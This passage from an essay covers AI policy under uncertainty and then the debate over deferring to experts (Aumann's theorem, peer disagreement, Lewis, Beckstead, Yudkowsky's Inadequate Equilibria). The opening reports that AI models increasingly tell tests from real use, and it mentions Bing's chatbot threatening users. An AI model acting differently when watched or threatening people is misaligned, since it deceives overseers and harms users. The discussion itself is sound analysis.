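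In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries, called this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, society may be unprepared for a danger that arrives quickly. The second edition, in February 2026, kept the idea and added that it had become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use, so good behavior in a test was weaker evidence than before. In Yudkowsky's tank story, a network failed by accident outside its training conditions. A model that can tell when it is being tested could fail in the same way more systematically.

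In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (February 2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued that requiring too much proof before regulating makes the evidence harder to get. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems (like a ban on a food ingredient), from process rules, which limit how developers go about it and often require documentation (like a nutrition label). They accept that a poor understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce the missing knowledge. They list fifteen such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Among the seven jurisdictions they compared, the United States had fully adopted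 only one of the fifteen, a government institute for AI safety.

Casper and his co-authors also argue that existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published an account of what had gone wrong. Researchers find it easier to measure whether a model makes openly racist statements than whether it has subtler biases. Disasters without precedent leave no record until they happen. Casper and his co-authors mention the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. Those nine flights were weak evidence of safety, because even with a 7 percent chance of disaster on every flight, all nine would be safe about half the time (0.93^9 ≈ 0.52). Challenger is also an example of ignoring relevant evidence, because engineers had warned that its rubber seals might fail in cold weather.

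Casper and colleagues are more critical of their opponents' motives. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare his words with recent statements on AI. They also complain that five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* also warns that demands for proof can be misused, and notes that people make them about discrimination by AI systems as well as about biological weapons. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it can't show that the evidence on AI is as strong as the evidence on tobacco was in 1965, when doctors had already studied large numbers of smokers who had died.

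The 2024 group had asked for strong evidence mainly before "highly committal policy", which is close to Casper and his co-authors' position on substantive rules. In July 2025, most of its members published *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues). They recommended that governments use policy to generate evidence, for example by encouraging companies to evaluate models before release and by protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. The two sides had therefore come close to agreeing on process rules.

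Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote that article, had taken a stricter line on predictions of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster has three ways to persuade a skeptic. She can use the record of similar events, as a car insurer does, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction from AI. She can calculate from a trusted model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids by counting thousands of small impacts and extrapolating to the rare large ones, but nobody has such a model of technological progress and politics. Otherwise she can only offer her own judgment, and they call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

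They support this with the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament in which people spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among practiced forecasters with good records. A quarter of the experts said at least 12 percent. A good record in other subjects can't settle who is right, because it consists mostly of forecasts about ordinary events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this one is worse. If the true risk of extinction were one in a million, that forecaster would overstate it by a factor of ten thousand.

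This is a strong objection to citing a particular probability of doom as if it were a measurement, but it doesn't follow that a government can ignore the danger. A policymaker deciding on a precaution needs to know whether the probability is above C / L. If the precaution is cheap enough, both medians in the tournament exceed that threshold. If it is so expensive that it is worth taking only above 1 percent, the two groups give opposite answers, and nobody has a good way to choose between them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer measures that would do some good even if the risk of extinction were negligible. They also believe that some of the stricter proposals would make things worse, but their doubts about forecasting should make them cautious about that prediction too.

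They also give a reason unrelated to accuracy. They argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials must be able to explain the probabilities they act on. Their example is a limit on releasing AI models openly for anyone to download and run. The irreversibility argument applies here because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall copies that people have downloaded. That is a reason to test a model more carefully before an open release, whatever one thinks about extinction. It's not enough to justify a ban, which would burden researchers and small companies from the first day, and whose benefit depends on the probability that the experts can't agree on.

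## Why defer to experts when your own argument seems decisive?

A person can check an argument, find nothing wrong with it, and then learn that most experts reject its conclusion. A reader who finds Yudkowsky's quantum essays convincing is in this position. She can allow for a hidden mistake in them, but she has to estimate the chance of one herself. Supporters of modest epistemology think she is still relying too much on her own judgment, and that she should give it no more weight than the judgment of anyone equally well placed. That usually means believing what the experts believe. Yudkowsky published a book against modest epistemology in 2017. The case for modest epistemology begins with a theorem about two people who exchange opinions.

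### Aumann's theorem

The theorem comes from Robert Aumann, whom Yudkowsky had used as his example of a religious expert on probability. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann considered two people with common priors, meaning that they would give a claim the same probability if they had the same information. He also assumed that their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that both people know both numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. He proved that the two numbers must then be equal, even if the two people have different information.

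One of his examples uses a coin that may be biased. Two people start out treating every degree of bias as equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. The first sees heads and gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. The second sees tails and gives heads a probability of 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw without having it described. Both now know that the coin has landed heads once and tails once, so both change their probability to 1/2.

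Two people can know each other's probabilities for a claim and still disagree. Aumann shows this with an abstract example that can be restated with cards. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that the card is the 1 or the 4. Ann learns only whether the card is in the lower pair or the upper pair. Bob learns only whether it is the 4. The card is in fact the 1, so Ann gives the claim a probability of 1/2, and Bob, who has ruled out the 4, gives it 1/3. Each can deduce the other's number. But Bob can't be sure that Ann knows his, because for all he knows the card is the 3, and then she couldn't rule out the 4.

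The disagreement ends if they speak. Bob announces 1/3, so each knows that the other knows the card isn't the 4. If the card were the 3, Ann would now drop to zero. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Bob infers that the card is in the lower pair, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

The proof starts with the set of all situations consistent with the two people's common knowledge. In each of them, the first person gives the claim the same probability, so that number is also the claim's average probability across the set. The same is true of the second person. Both averages use the same prior and the same set, so the two probabilities are equal.

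The theorem doesn't imply that people should meet in the middle. Suppose two coins both land heads, and two people each see a different coin. Each estimates a 1/2 chance that both are heads. Anyone who had seen tails would have said zero, so when they hear each other's estimates, each becomes certain that both coins landed heads. The theorem also doesn't imply that people who agree will be right.

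Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily". He thought this might count against the assumption of common priors, but not conclusively, because people may also suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. A layperson who disagrees with physicists about many-worlds can therefore accept his theorem and say that the physicists are making such an error, as Yudkowsky did, but she needs a reason to think the error is theirs rather than hers.

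### Whether disagreements are honest

Few people satisfy Aumann's assumptions exactly, but Cowen and Hanson (2004) argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that this matters less than one might expect. In their example, John and Mary each glimpse a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If Mary wants to identify the car, she has no reason to favor her own glimpse just because it was hers. She may have better eyesight, but in that case John should favor her glimpse too.

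The two economists collect results that relax the assumptions one at a time. People don't have to be certain that they have understood each other or that the other is honest. If they think a misunderstanding is unlikely, only a small disagreement can remain. They can also have plenty of biases, as long as some part of them tries to correct for these, like a chief executive who treats reports from unreliable staff as data. The theory also provides a test. After Mary gives her estimate, she should be unable to predict whether John's next one will be higher or lower than hers. In ordinary arguments people can usually predict this easily, which suggests that somebody is ignoring the information in the other person's opinion.

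The assumption of common priors does matter, since people with different priors can disagree forever. Cowen and Hanson doubt that people are born with different opinions on every subject they later argue about, because there are more such subjects than human DNA could encode. But people could easily be born with a tendency to think they reason better than others. Chance influences, such as a person's mood when she first hears about a subject, could then produce endless disputes. In one survey they cite, 94 percent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

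People object to this kind of self-flattery in others, such as when a judge stays on a case in which he has an interest. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most disagreements are dishonest in the sense that people violate a standard they hold others to, usually without noticing.

This is a good argument against someone who trusts herself over the experts only because her reasoning feels convincing, but it is weaker against someone with evidence that she has an advantage. It also leaves open which differences in priors are rational. Hanson has tried to answer that question by asking where priors come from. If Mary thinks she could just as easily have ended up with John's prior, and he with hers, it is hard to see why she should prefer the one she got. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a LessWrong post, calls this proposal interesting but not clearly right, and describes the common prior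 assumption as a major crux for arguments in favor of modesty.

### Following the majority

In *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, the programmer Hal Finney (2007) offered readers of Overcoming Bias a simpler argument that doesn't require common priors. He proposed that the average opinion of humanity is a better guide on most issues than his own judgment, so people should start from the majority view and leave it only for very strong reasons.

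He pictured opinions on a question as a bell curve whose peak is a short distance from the truth. The people closer to the truth than the peak are always a minority. If the peak is off by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely opinions spread), about 34 percent of people are closer. If it is off by a quarter, only about 19 percent are. Someone who can't tell whether she is in that minority will do better on average by adopting the opinion at the peak.

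The result depends on the shape of the curve. If nine people correctly guess that a jar holds 100 beans and a tenth guesses 1,100, the average is 200, and nine of the ten would do worse by adopting it. Hanson also asked practical questions in *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, including whether babies count, what to do about people who don't understand the question, and what happens if the average differs from the view of the obvious experts. Humanity's average opinion on quantum mechanics would be of little use, since most people have never considered the measurement problem.

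### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers usually discuss a simpler case, in which a person disagrees with an epistemic peer, someone who has the same evidence and is equally likely to judge it correctly. David Christensen's standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends, who have often done this before and been right equally often, add a tip and split the total in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. It seems clear that both should become much less confident until they check with a calculator. Christensen's *Epistemology of disagreement* (2007, reprinted in 2018) argues that disagreement from competent people should often lower our confidence on less trivial subjects too.

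Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defended the equal weight view, on which people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. He argued that denying this view leads to an absurdity. Suppose two equally good judges watch a hundred close horse races and often disagree about which horse won. If one of them may favor her own answer each time, she can conclude that the other made most of the mistakes, and so that she is the better judge, without checking a single result.

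The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2010) rejects equal weighting because it can discard the evidence that two people who disagree started with. If the evidence for a claim supports a probability of 0.2, and one person judges it correctly while her peer mistakenly says 0.8, equal weighting would move both to 0.5. Kelly's total evidence view counts the original evidence along with the two opinions. The opinions balance each other, so the evidence should pull the answer below 0.5.

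Kelly seems right about what the total evidence supports, but people may find his advice hard to follow. The person who said 0.8 also thinks the evidence is on her side, so she could sincerely try to apply the total evidence view and still end up above 0.5. People can at least apply equal weighting before they know who made the mistake. It makes the person who was right less accurate, and whether that is acceptable depends on how often a person who feels sure in such a dispute turns out to be right.

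### Beckstead's version

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead turned these ideas into practical guidelines in a LessWrong essay, "Common Sense as a Prior". He wanted people to start from what he called elite common sense, which is how a broad group of trustworthy people would think if they were trying to be accurate.

The group consists of people who are trustworthy by clear signs that many others would accept, such as academic achievement or business success. As a rough guide, he suggested the top tenth of people with an Ivy League-level education. He warned readers against choosing people who impress them personally, because those people are likely to share the readers' blind spots. For a layperson, following elite common sense on a technical subject would usually mean listening to the specialists.

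Beckstead had no formula for combining the group's opinions. He suspected that a straight average gives cranks too much weight, and he cared more about how the group reasons than about what it currently believes. A person can therefore disagree with the group if she has information or analysis that would change its mind. She can test this by trying to convince a wide range of impressive people.

Winning an argument is weak evidence that the winner is right. The world's smartest creationist could easily beat an ordinary high school student in a debate about evolution, but Beckstead thinks the student should hardly change his mind. The student knows there are better debaters on both sides, so he learns little about evolution from his own failure to answer.

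People can also be right without being able to explain why. In a case Beckstead cites, villagers in Java treated night blindness by dropping the juice of lightly roasted lamb's liver into children's eyes. They then fed the children the rest of the liver, which they did not consider part of the treatment. The children benefited from eating the liver, which is rich in vitamin A. A visitor who refuted the villagers' explanation would have been wrong to conclude that the practice didn't work.

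Many-worlds soon came up in the comments. Yudkowsky gave theories with a single world a negligible probability. Jonah Sinick, whom Beckstead had thanked for his help with the essay, answered that even if he read the quantum essays and found them compelling, he would not disagree confidently with the leading physicists, because they had thought about the subject for decades and he would probably be missing something they knew. Another commenter distinguished knowledge of a subject from skill at reasoning. On this view, someone who hears only terrible arguments from a position's best defenders can reject it without knowing as much as they do. This is a fair reply when an outsider can find and follow the experts' reasons. But the villagers also gave bad reasons, so bad reasons alone may not be enough to reject a position.

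### Lewis's stronger version

In *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), Gregory Lewis went further, arguing that a person should give her own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally well-placed person. He thought her final belief should be the one that an idealized consensus of experts would support. Lewis, who worked on catastrophic biological risks, published the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum one day after Yudkowsky posted the first chapter of his book there.

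His main argument is an appeal to symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of whether a tree is an oak. They have shared all their reasons, but Adam still gives it a probability of 0.8 and Beatrice 0.4. Oliver, an outsider, knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equally reliable, so his best estimate is 0.6. If they disagreed like this about 10,000 trees, Oliver would make smaller errors by averaging their estimates than by favoring either person. Adam knows everything about their reliability that Oliver knows, so he should say 0.6 too.

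Adam may object that he has a good reason, the shape of the leaves, which Oliver's method ignores. Lewis answers that Adam has already used the leaves to reach 0.8. If he moves to 0.6 and then adjusts upward because of the leaves, he counts them twice.

Experts deserve more weight than peers. Lewis compares a layperson's judgment to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, since someone who can read the atomic clock learns practically nothing more from the sundial. His rough rule for everyday use is to find the plausible group of experts, believe what they agree on, and have little confidence in any answer if they disagree. The polls show no majority for any interpretation of quantum mechanics, so under this rule many-worlds and its rivals all deserve little confidence. Lewis lists many-worlds among the subjects on which he finds rationalists especially overconfident.

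A person may rely on her own judgment where there are no experts or peers, or on matters of personal taste. A new argument or new data can also justify departing from the current consensus, but only as far as the experts would move after hearing it. Lewis recommends telling them and seeing how much they change their minds. If they barely do, the argument was probably weaker than it looked.

Someone who thinks the experts are biased has to answer "How are you better?" Economists may have ideological biases, but amateur economists may have the same ones and know less. Lewis also distrusts arguments that the experts have certainly heard. A student on an introductory course learns that a minimum wage can put low-paid workers out of work. Economists know that argument but remain divided on whether minimum wages do much harm, so they presumably know something else that the student doesn't.

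It is less clear that physicists have considered Yudkowsky's argument from description length in the same way. Lewis's test would be to explain the argument to a group of physicists and count how many change their minds.

### Eleven opinions about one claim

A worked example shows how much these rules can ask of a person. Suppose a reader is 95 percent sure of some claim, and ten experts each give it a probability of 30 percent. If she treats them all as peers and takes a simple average, she gets

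(0.95 + 10 × 0.30) / 11 = 3.95 / 11 ≈ 0.36

She should now think that the claim is probably false. But suppose she discovers that all ten experts learned the same line of reasoning from the same textbook and that few of them have checked it. She decides that together they are worth only two independent opinions:

(0.95 + 2 × 0.30) / 3 = 1.55 / 3 ≈ 0.52

The claim is now slightly more likely than not, although no expert has changed his mind.

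The reader might also think she is more competent than the experts on this question. But to stay 90 percent confident against ten independent experts, her opinion would have to carry as much weight as 120 of theirs. Against the equivalent of two experts, it would have to carry as much weight as 24. It is much easier to find a reason to doubt a consensus than to justify remaining nearly certain it is wrong.

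Much of the dispute about modesty is therefore about how independent and competent the experts are. Lewis points out that averaging many guesses reduces random error. The average of 100 independent guesses has an expected error about a tenth that of a single guess. Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, however many people one asks.

Large groups also magnify small differences in competence. The philosopher Hawthorne studies versions of Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If each has only a 45 percent chance, the majority is right about 16 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

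Deference can make opinions less independent. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* described unpublished simulations in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each blending a private observation with the average guess so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the average approaches the right answer. If everyone after the first person gives half the weight to the crowd, the first person's observation still makes up about 11 percent of the average after 100 guesses, instead of 1 percent. However, Clearer Thinking, a website on reasoning, cites research in which structured discussion improved group averages because the less accurate members changed their minds more than the others did.

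Simple averaging is only a rough model of equal weighting. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, found that the most obvious formal versions of the view are untenable for someone who follows Bayes's rule. One difficulty is that the result can depend on whether peers average before or after seeing new evidence. Suppose two peers assign a claim probabilities of 20 and 80 percent. If they average to 50 and then see evidence that multiplies the odds by four, they end at 80 percent. If they see the evidence first, they move to 50 and 94 percent, which average to 72. Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, raised a problem of this kind for Elga's version.

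Averaging the logarithms of the odds avoids the trouble with order. In the ten-expert example it gives 38 percent, or 60 percent if the ten experts count as two. But any average assumes that the experts are giving different readings of much the same evidence. If everyone had started at even odds and then found separate evidence, the reader should multiply the likelihood ratios instead. Ten experts at 30 percent would then lower her probability to about 0.4 percent. She needs to know where the experts' opinions came from before she can decide how to combine them.

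### Who counts as an expert?

A person can't defer to the experts until she has decided who they are. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who wants to know whether a much more powerful explosive is possible. Specialists in explosives would mostly have said no, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Similarly, most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion are theists, perhaps because religious people are more likely to choose the subject.

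Lewis suggests checking whether members of one group changed their minds after talking to the other, or whether a third party with access to both took a side. The American government, for instance, acted on the physicists' view. This is sensible, but it requires judgment about the subject. One has to understand something about the bomb to know that the question about explosives was really about nuclear physics. Lewis admits that in hard cases the search for the right experts starts to resemble the inside view it was meant to replace.

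People can also choose the experts to suit their conclusions. The commenter Wei Dai challenged Beckstead with the case of a Blu-ray copy-protection system. An analyst had expected it to last ten years, but someone broke it about a month after the first protected discs came out. Beckstead and Yudkowsky then disagreed about whether Beckstead's rule required the film studios to use the opinion of educated people in general or to try to find a leading cryptographer. Yudkowsky worried that people would redefine the elite after learning the answer. Beckstead replied that they should choose their signs of trustworthiness in advance and keep to them.

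A related objection is that modesty would leave people with hardly any beliefs. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that in philosophy there is always someone, such as a radical skeptic, whom one can't persuade. Elga denies that equal weighting has this result. People who disagree about abortion typically also disagree about many connected moral and factual questions, so neither side regards the other as equally reliable on the subject. That reply lets people keep their beliefs, but it weakens modesty somewhat, since it also lets them discount opponents who disagree with them about enough other things.

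### Does modesty undermine itself?

Lewis concedes that only a minority of epistemologists accept views like his, so if people should believe what the experts believe, it seems they should reject modesty. The philosopher Brian Weatherson raises this objection against the equal weight view, which philosophers also dispute.

Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that the objection defeats any view that tells people to give ground on every subject, including disagreement itself. He recommends giving ground on many other subjects but not on that one. He argues that any consistent method needs this exception, even though it looks convenient. A consumer magazine that reviews other consumer magazines can't tell its readers to follow both a rival's advice on toasters and its own. Lewis makes a similar exception and calls it inelegant.

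Others have responded to the charge of self-defeat in different ways. Finney argued that overconfidence was unlikely to explain his attachment to a view on which he should trust himself less. Bogardus (2009) defends equal weighting against the charge by distinguishing knowledge by direct acquaintance from knowledge based on reports. But a believer in many-worlds could equally claim to see directly that the theory is true. Christensen told the magazine 3:16 that opposition from excellent epistemologists had made him significantly less confident in his view, though he suspected he was still a bit more confident than the view allows.

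Some of the opposing experts may also be answering a different question. Daoust describes a common argument that rational people must regard their own standards as among the most reliable, because otherwise they should switch to better ones. But trusting a physicist about physics may follow from a person's own standards, just as trusting a thermometer about temperature does. Lewis similarly suspects that many of his opponents mean that people are entitled to hold firm, not that doing so will make them more accurate. The objection shows that modesty can't be a rule without exceptions, but it gives a layperson little reason to think that her opinion about quantum mechanics is more reliable than a physicist's.

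### Would anyone discover anything?

Lewis agrees that nobody would find the experts' mistakes if everyone deferred, but he replies that people can investigate an idea without believing it. They can track their own impression of a question separately from what they finally believe. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who defends unorthodox views on monetary policy to push the profession toward the truth, but says he would implement the consensus policy if someone made him dictator.

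A researcher can reasonably spend years on a theory that she thinks has a 10 percent chance of being right, if success would be valuable enough, though many people may be unable to do so. Cowen and Hanson note that unreasonably optimistic scientists may work harder and so advance knowledge. Lewis allows that groundbreaking research may require overconfidence, but he thinks the community should correct for it instead of celebrating it.

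Modesty also makes people slow to correct mistakes. Someone who has found a real mistake must keep thinking that she is probably wrong until enough experts agree with her, which could take decades if they have no reason to listen to her. Lewis mentions slavery as a case where such a delay did terrible harm. He accepts this drawback because he thinks mavericks are wrong more often than they are right, and because modesty also protects people from mistaken enthusiasms. He writes that even the contrarians with the best reputations are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. This is his impression, and he gives no count of their successes and failures.

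## When can an outsider justifiably overrule the experts?

Yudkowsky answered the modest view in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book he published online in November 2017. In it, he defends disagreement with experts on different grounds from those in his 2008 quantum essays. In those essays, he argued that physicists had followed the rules of science correctly and still got the wrong answer, because the rules were weaker than probability theory. In the book, he asks whether the people in charge of a question would gain anything by getting it right, and whether they could act on the right answer if they had it. The answer differs between institutions, so he no longer needs a verdict on science as a whole.

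Yudkowsky sometimes defers completely. His example in the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, is the price of a large company's shares relative to other shares over the next few months. Banks and hedge funds pay people with doctorates in physics to find mistakes in such prices, and these people soon learn whether they were right. Anyone who spots a mistake can make money by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price. Yudkowsky therefore adopts the market's opinion and regards any urge to second-guess it as folly. The rest of the book is about what happens when some of these conditions are missing.

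### Efficient, inexploitable and inadequate

A price is efficient, relative to a particular person, if she can't predict its average future change. Suppose a share has a 30 percent chance of rising by $10, a 20 percent chance of falling by $15, and otherwise stays where it is. The average change is

0.3 × $10 − 0.2 × $15 = $0

She knows that the price may jump, but she can't expect to profit from buying or selling.

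Some mistakes are not exploitable, meaning that people who notice them cannot profit from them. Yudkowsky imagines a boom town with 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 buyers who wrongly believe that prices can only go up. Professional investors expect a crash. If these were shares, the investors could borrow some, sell them at the high price and buy them back after the fall, and their selling would bring the price down. Nobody can do that with a house, so the optimists bid against each other until half of them give up, and prices stay too high. A bargain would not last, though, because any investor could buy it. A sensible buyer in this town can therefore trust her feeling that a house costs too much, but she should be more suspicious of a feeling that one is very cheap.

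Adequacy extends the idea beyond prices. A field is adequate at some task, at a given cost, if people have already taken the opportunities to do it at that cost. For example, medicine is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if no untaken opportunities to do so remain. In Yudkowsky's toy model of how research could fail this test, academics take any project that earns them two citations per day of work, and grantmakers fund any project that brings them enough prestige per dollar. A project that would save a hundred years of healthy life per dollar, but bring few citations and no prestige, never happens. If the academics alone had the wrong motive, one altruistic researcher could fix the problem, since grantmakers would fund her. When both groups have the wrong motive, she can't get funding, and an altruistic grantmaker can't find a researcher.

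People inside a bad system compete hard for whatever it rewards, so an outsider who does the neglected task well should not expect money or fame for it. Many would-be contrarians miss this, and Yudkowsky calls the opposite assumption the Free Energy Fallacy. During the 2016 presidential campaign, one betting market priced a Clinton victory at 60 cents on the dollar while another priced a Trump victory at 20 cents. Someone who bought both would have paid 80 cents and received a dollar if either candidate won, a gain of 25 percent. But the first market took 10 percent of profits and 5 percent of withdrawals and limited each bet to $850. Yudkowsky worked out that, after tax, he could expect to make little more than $30 by buying Clinton shares there. The price gap existed because of these same fees.

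### Three ways to get stuck

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of failure into three groups. In one, the people who make a decision gain little from making it well. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) illustrates this with made-up scores for how a central banker might feel about each result, in a profession that regards creating a lot of money as irresponsible:

| Policy | Economy booms | Economy collapses |
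|---|---|---|
| Create little money | +10 | 0 |
| Create a lot of money | +10 | −10 |

Suppose the banker gives the cautious policy a 40 percent chance of producing a boom and the bold one a 65 percent chance. The cautious policy is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to her, and the bold one 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 10 = 3. She chooses caution even though she knows the bold policy would be better for the country.

In other cases somebody has the necessary information but can't get anyone to believe it. Economists illustrate this with used cars. A seller knows whether his car is sound, but he would say it was sound either way, so buyers learn little from his word. Yudkowsky's main example is about babies who can't digest food and have to be fed through a vein. The standard American formula used soybean oil as its fat, and many of the babies developed liver damage. He quotes a trial in babies who already had this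 damage. Of the 49 who received soybean oil, 18 died or needed a liver transplant (37 percent), compared with 4 of the 42 who received fish oil (9 percent).

For years only one American hospital, in Boston, provided the fish-oil version, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines. Alexander guesses that about 10,000 families had an affected child. If a tenth of the parents looked into it, and a tenth of those could tell a real danger from the many false ones on the internet, about a hundred people would be left to petition the government. Officials hear from many angry groups of that size and can't easily tell which are right. The Food and Drug Administration approved the fish-oil product in 2018.

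People can also be stuck in an arrangement that all of them would like to leave. Game theorists call a situation a Nash equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. For example, buyers and sellers use the classified-advertising site Craigslist because that is where they can find each other. A better site would fail if people tried it one at a time, since the first to arrive would have nobody to trade with. Yudkowsky thinks science has a similar problem. Universities hire researchers who publish in prestigious journals, and those journals prefer discoveries to repetitions of earlier experiments. A young researcher who spent her time checking other people's results would do useful work but might never get a job.

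In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Scott Aaronson called the book one of the finest things Yudkowsky had written, but doubted that most failures need such elaborate explanations. When he had fought bureaucracies himself, about two times in three he eventually reached an "empty skull", one person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. One of Alexander's readers answered that stupidity can't be the whole explanation, because competition usually replaces stupid managers. Where it doesn't, the reader argued, something must be protecting them, and Yudkowsky is trying to describe that protection.

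The theory removes a reason to defer to experts, but it gives no reason to think they are wrong. For example, a physicist who favors the wrong interpretation of quantum mechanics loses nothing, because her predictions are the same, and nobody can make money by correcting her. Physicists' opinions on interpretation therefore deserve less trust than share prices. A reader who accepts this should give less weight to polls of physicists, but she still needs a good argument for the many-worlds interpretation.

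### Against modesty

Yudkowsky's first complaint about modest epistemology is that nobody applies it consistently. When he pressed an advocate to state the view formally, the man suggested that people think of their brains as receivers handed out at random, so that nobody can assume hers is better than average. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't believe in God, since most people do. The man answered, "Just no," and Yudkowsky asked why he couldn't say the same about collapse in quantum mechanics. Someone who sets the majority aside on religion is using her own judgment about when to defer. She could choose to count only members of the National Academy of Sciences, who are mostly unbelievers, but a believer could choose to count only priests. This is a good reply to Finney, who wanted to start from the average opinion of humanity. It is a weaker reply to Lewis, who counts only the opinions of plausible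 experts and admits that finding them takes judgment.

He also objects that modesty makes people throw away evidence about themselves. Many patients in psychiatric hospitals have believed they were far more intelligent than any human, and all of them were wrong. If a machine someday became that intelligent but considered only how often such beliefs had been right, it would have to conclude that it was probably a patient. Bayes's rule requires a reasoner to use everything she knows, so she should estimate her accuracy from her particular methods and practice, and not just from thinking well of her own reasoning, as nearly everyone does.

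Alexander shows how this can go wrong. He recalls a psychiatric ward in Ypsilanti, Michigan, where three patients each believed that he was Jesus Christ and could see that the other two were deluded. He imagines one arguing that he has special evidence, because an archangel told him so, while his rival only saw a dove. Alexander hears a similar argument when he tells people that partisan news misleads most readers. They agree, but say that they get their own facts from Vox, which uses real statistics. Using more details about oneself improves the estimate only if those details correlate with being right. Confidence doesn't show that they do, since the patient is as sure about his archangel as Yudkowsky is about Bayes's rule.

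In *living in an inadequate world*, a later chapter of the book, Yudkowsky also argues that modest people are often trying to avoid being an arrogant kind of person. When asked whether a doctor is right, they hear a question about whether they rank above doctors. For example, when he visited people in Europe who worked on existential risk, they asked why his institute thought it could do better than universities. He explained that individual donations funded it, so its researchers could spend years on one problem without publishing constantly. His listeners seemed to take this as a claim to be better than professors. A person who defers in order to look humble will defer to good and bad institutions alike.

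Alexander thinks this explanation proves too much. If John, who has never taken a mathematics class, announces a proof of a famous conjecture, people will assume he is mistaken. They may be using a rule that is nearly always right, and someone who misapplies the same rule elsewhere isn't necessarily protecting anyone's status.

Yudkowsky's own alternative is to check each case. He describes two encounters with American medicine. When his then-girlfriend got a headache and saw lopsided blobs of color, he feared a stroke and was alarmed that the emergency room kept her waiting. It was her first migraine, and he expects that every nurse there knew it. In the second case, a dermatologist diagnosed his dandruff as eczema and prescribed a steroid cream that didn't cure it. Eight years later he read online that a fungus often causes dandruff, ordered an antifungal shampoo from Thailand at twice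 the strength sold in American shops, and soon had little trouble with dandruff. He concluded that doctors' competence, compared with what he can find by searching, varies a lot. He now checks diagnoses online but doesn't fully trust his own reading either.

The same approach led him to defer to particular people. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, money or effort they can't get back. He wanted to write a careful lesson, while she wanted to find volunteers and improvise. The lesson took two months to write and failed badly. He was better known as a teacher of reasoning at the time, so an outsider would probably have backed him. Afterward he became reluctant to disagree with Salamon once she had heard his reasons, and he decided never to prepare carefully anything he could try immediately.

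Yudkowsky therefore advises running cheap experiments, betting on disagreements and using the results to revise one's views on both the question and one's own reliability. A person who always defers never gets those results. However, in a later chapter he tells startup founders not to show users a prototype until they have a hypothesis that the users' reactions could confirm or refute. Aaronson sides with the founders, since users may react in ways that nobody thought to ask about. Aaronson seems right, and Yudkowsky's own experience with Salamon supports him.

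Yudkowsky wrote that he would take modesty more seriously if he saw its supporters outperform him and others. Alexander calls these "very artificial goalposts", because modesty is mainly useful for preventing mistakes. His father used to come home from sales presentations convinced that he should buy a share in a holiday property. He never found the flaw in the pitch, but he didn't buy, because the family would remind him that other buyers had found the salespeople just as convincing and had regretted it. Nobody becomes famous for avoiding mistakes like this, so a list of great achievements will always make modesty look worse than it is.

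### The Bank of Japan

The book's leading example of a successful disagreement began with a footnote in a report on how fast AI might improve itself. Yudkowsky wanted to estimate the growth rate of an economy at the technological frontier. He chose not to use Japan because he thought its central bank was badly mismanaging the economy by creating too little money. A friend he calls John asked how he claimed to know this. John could think of plenty of other reasons for Japan's slump, including an aging population, a shortage of women in paid work and heavy regulation. John also had reasons to doubt Yudkowsky in particular, because he had seen him endorse Gary Taubes's theory of obesity and had won money from him in a bet on how fast AI would improve.

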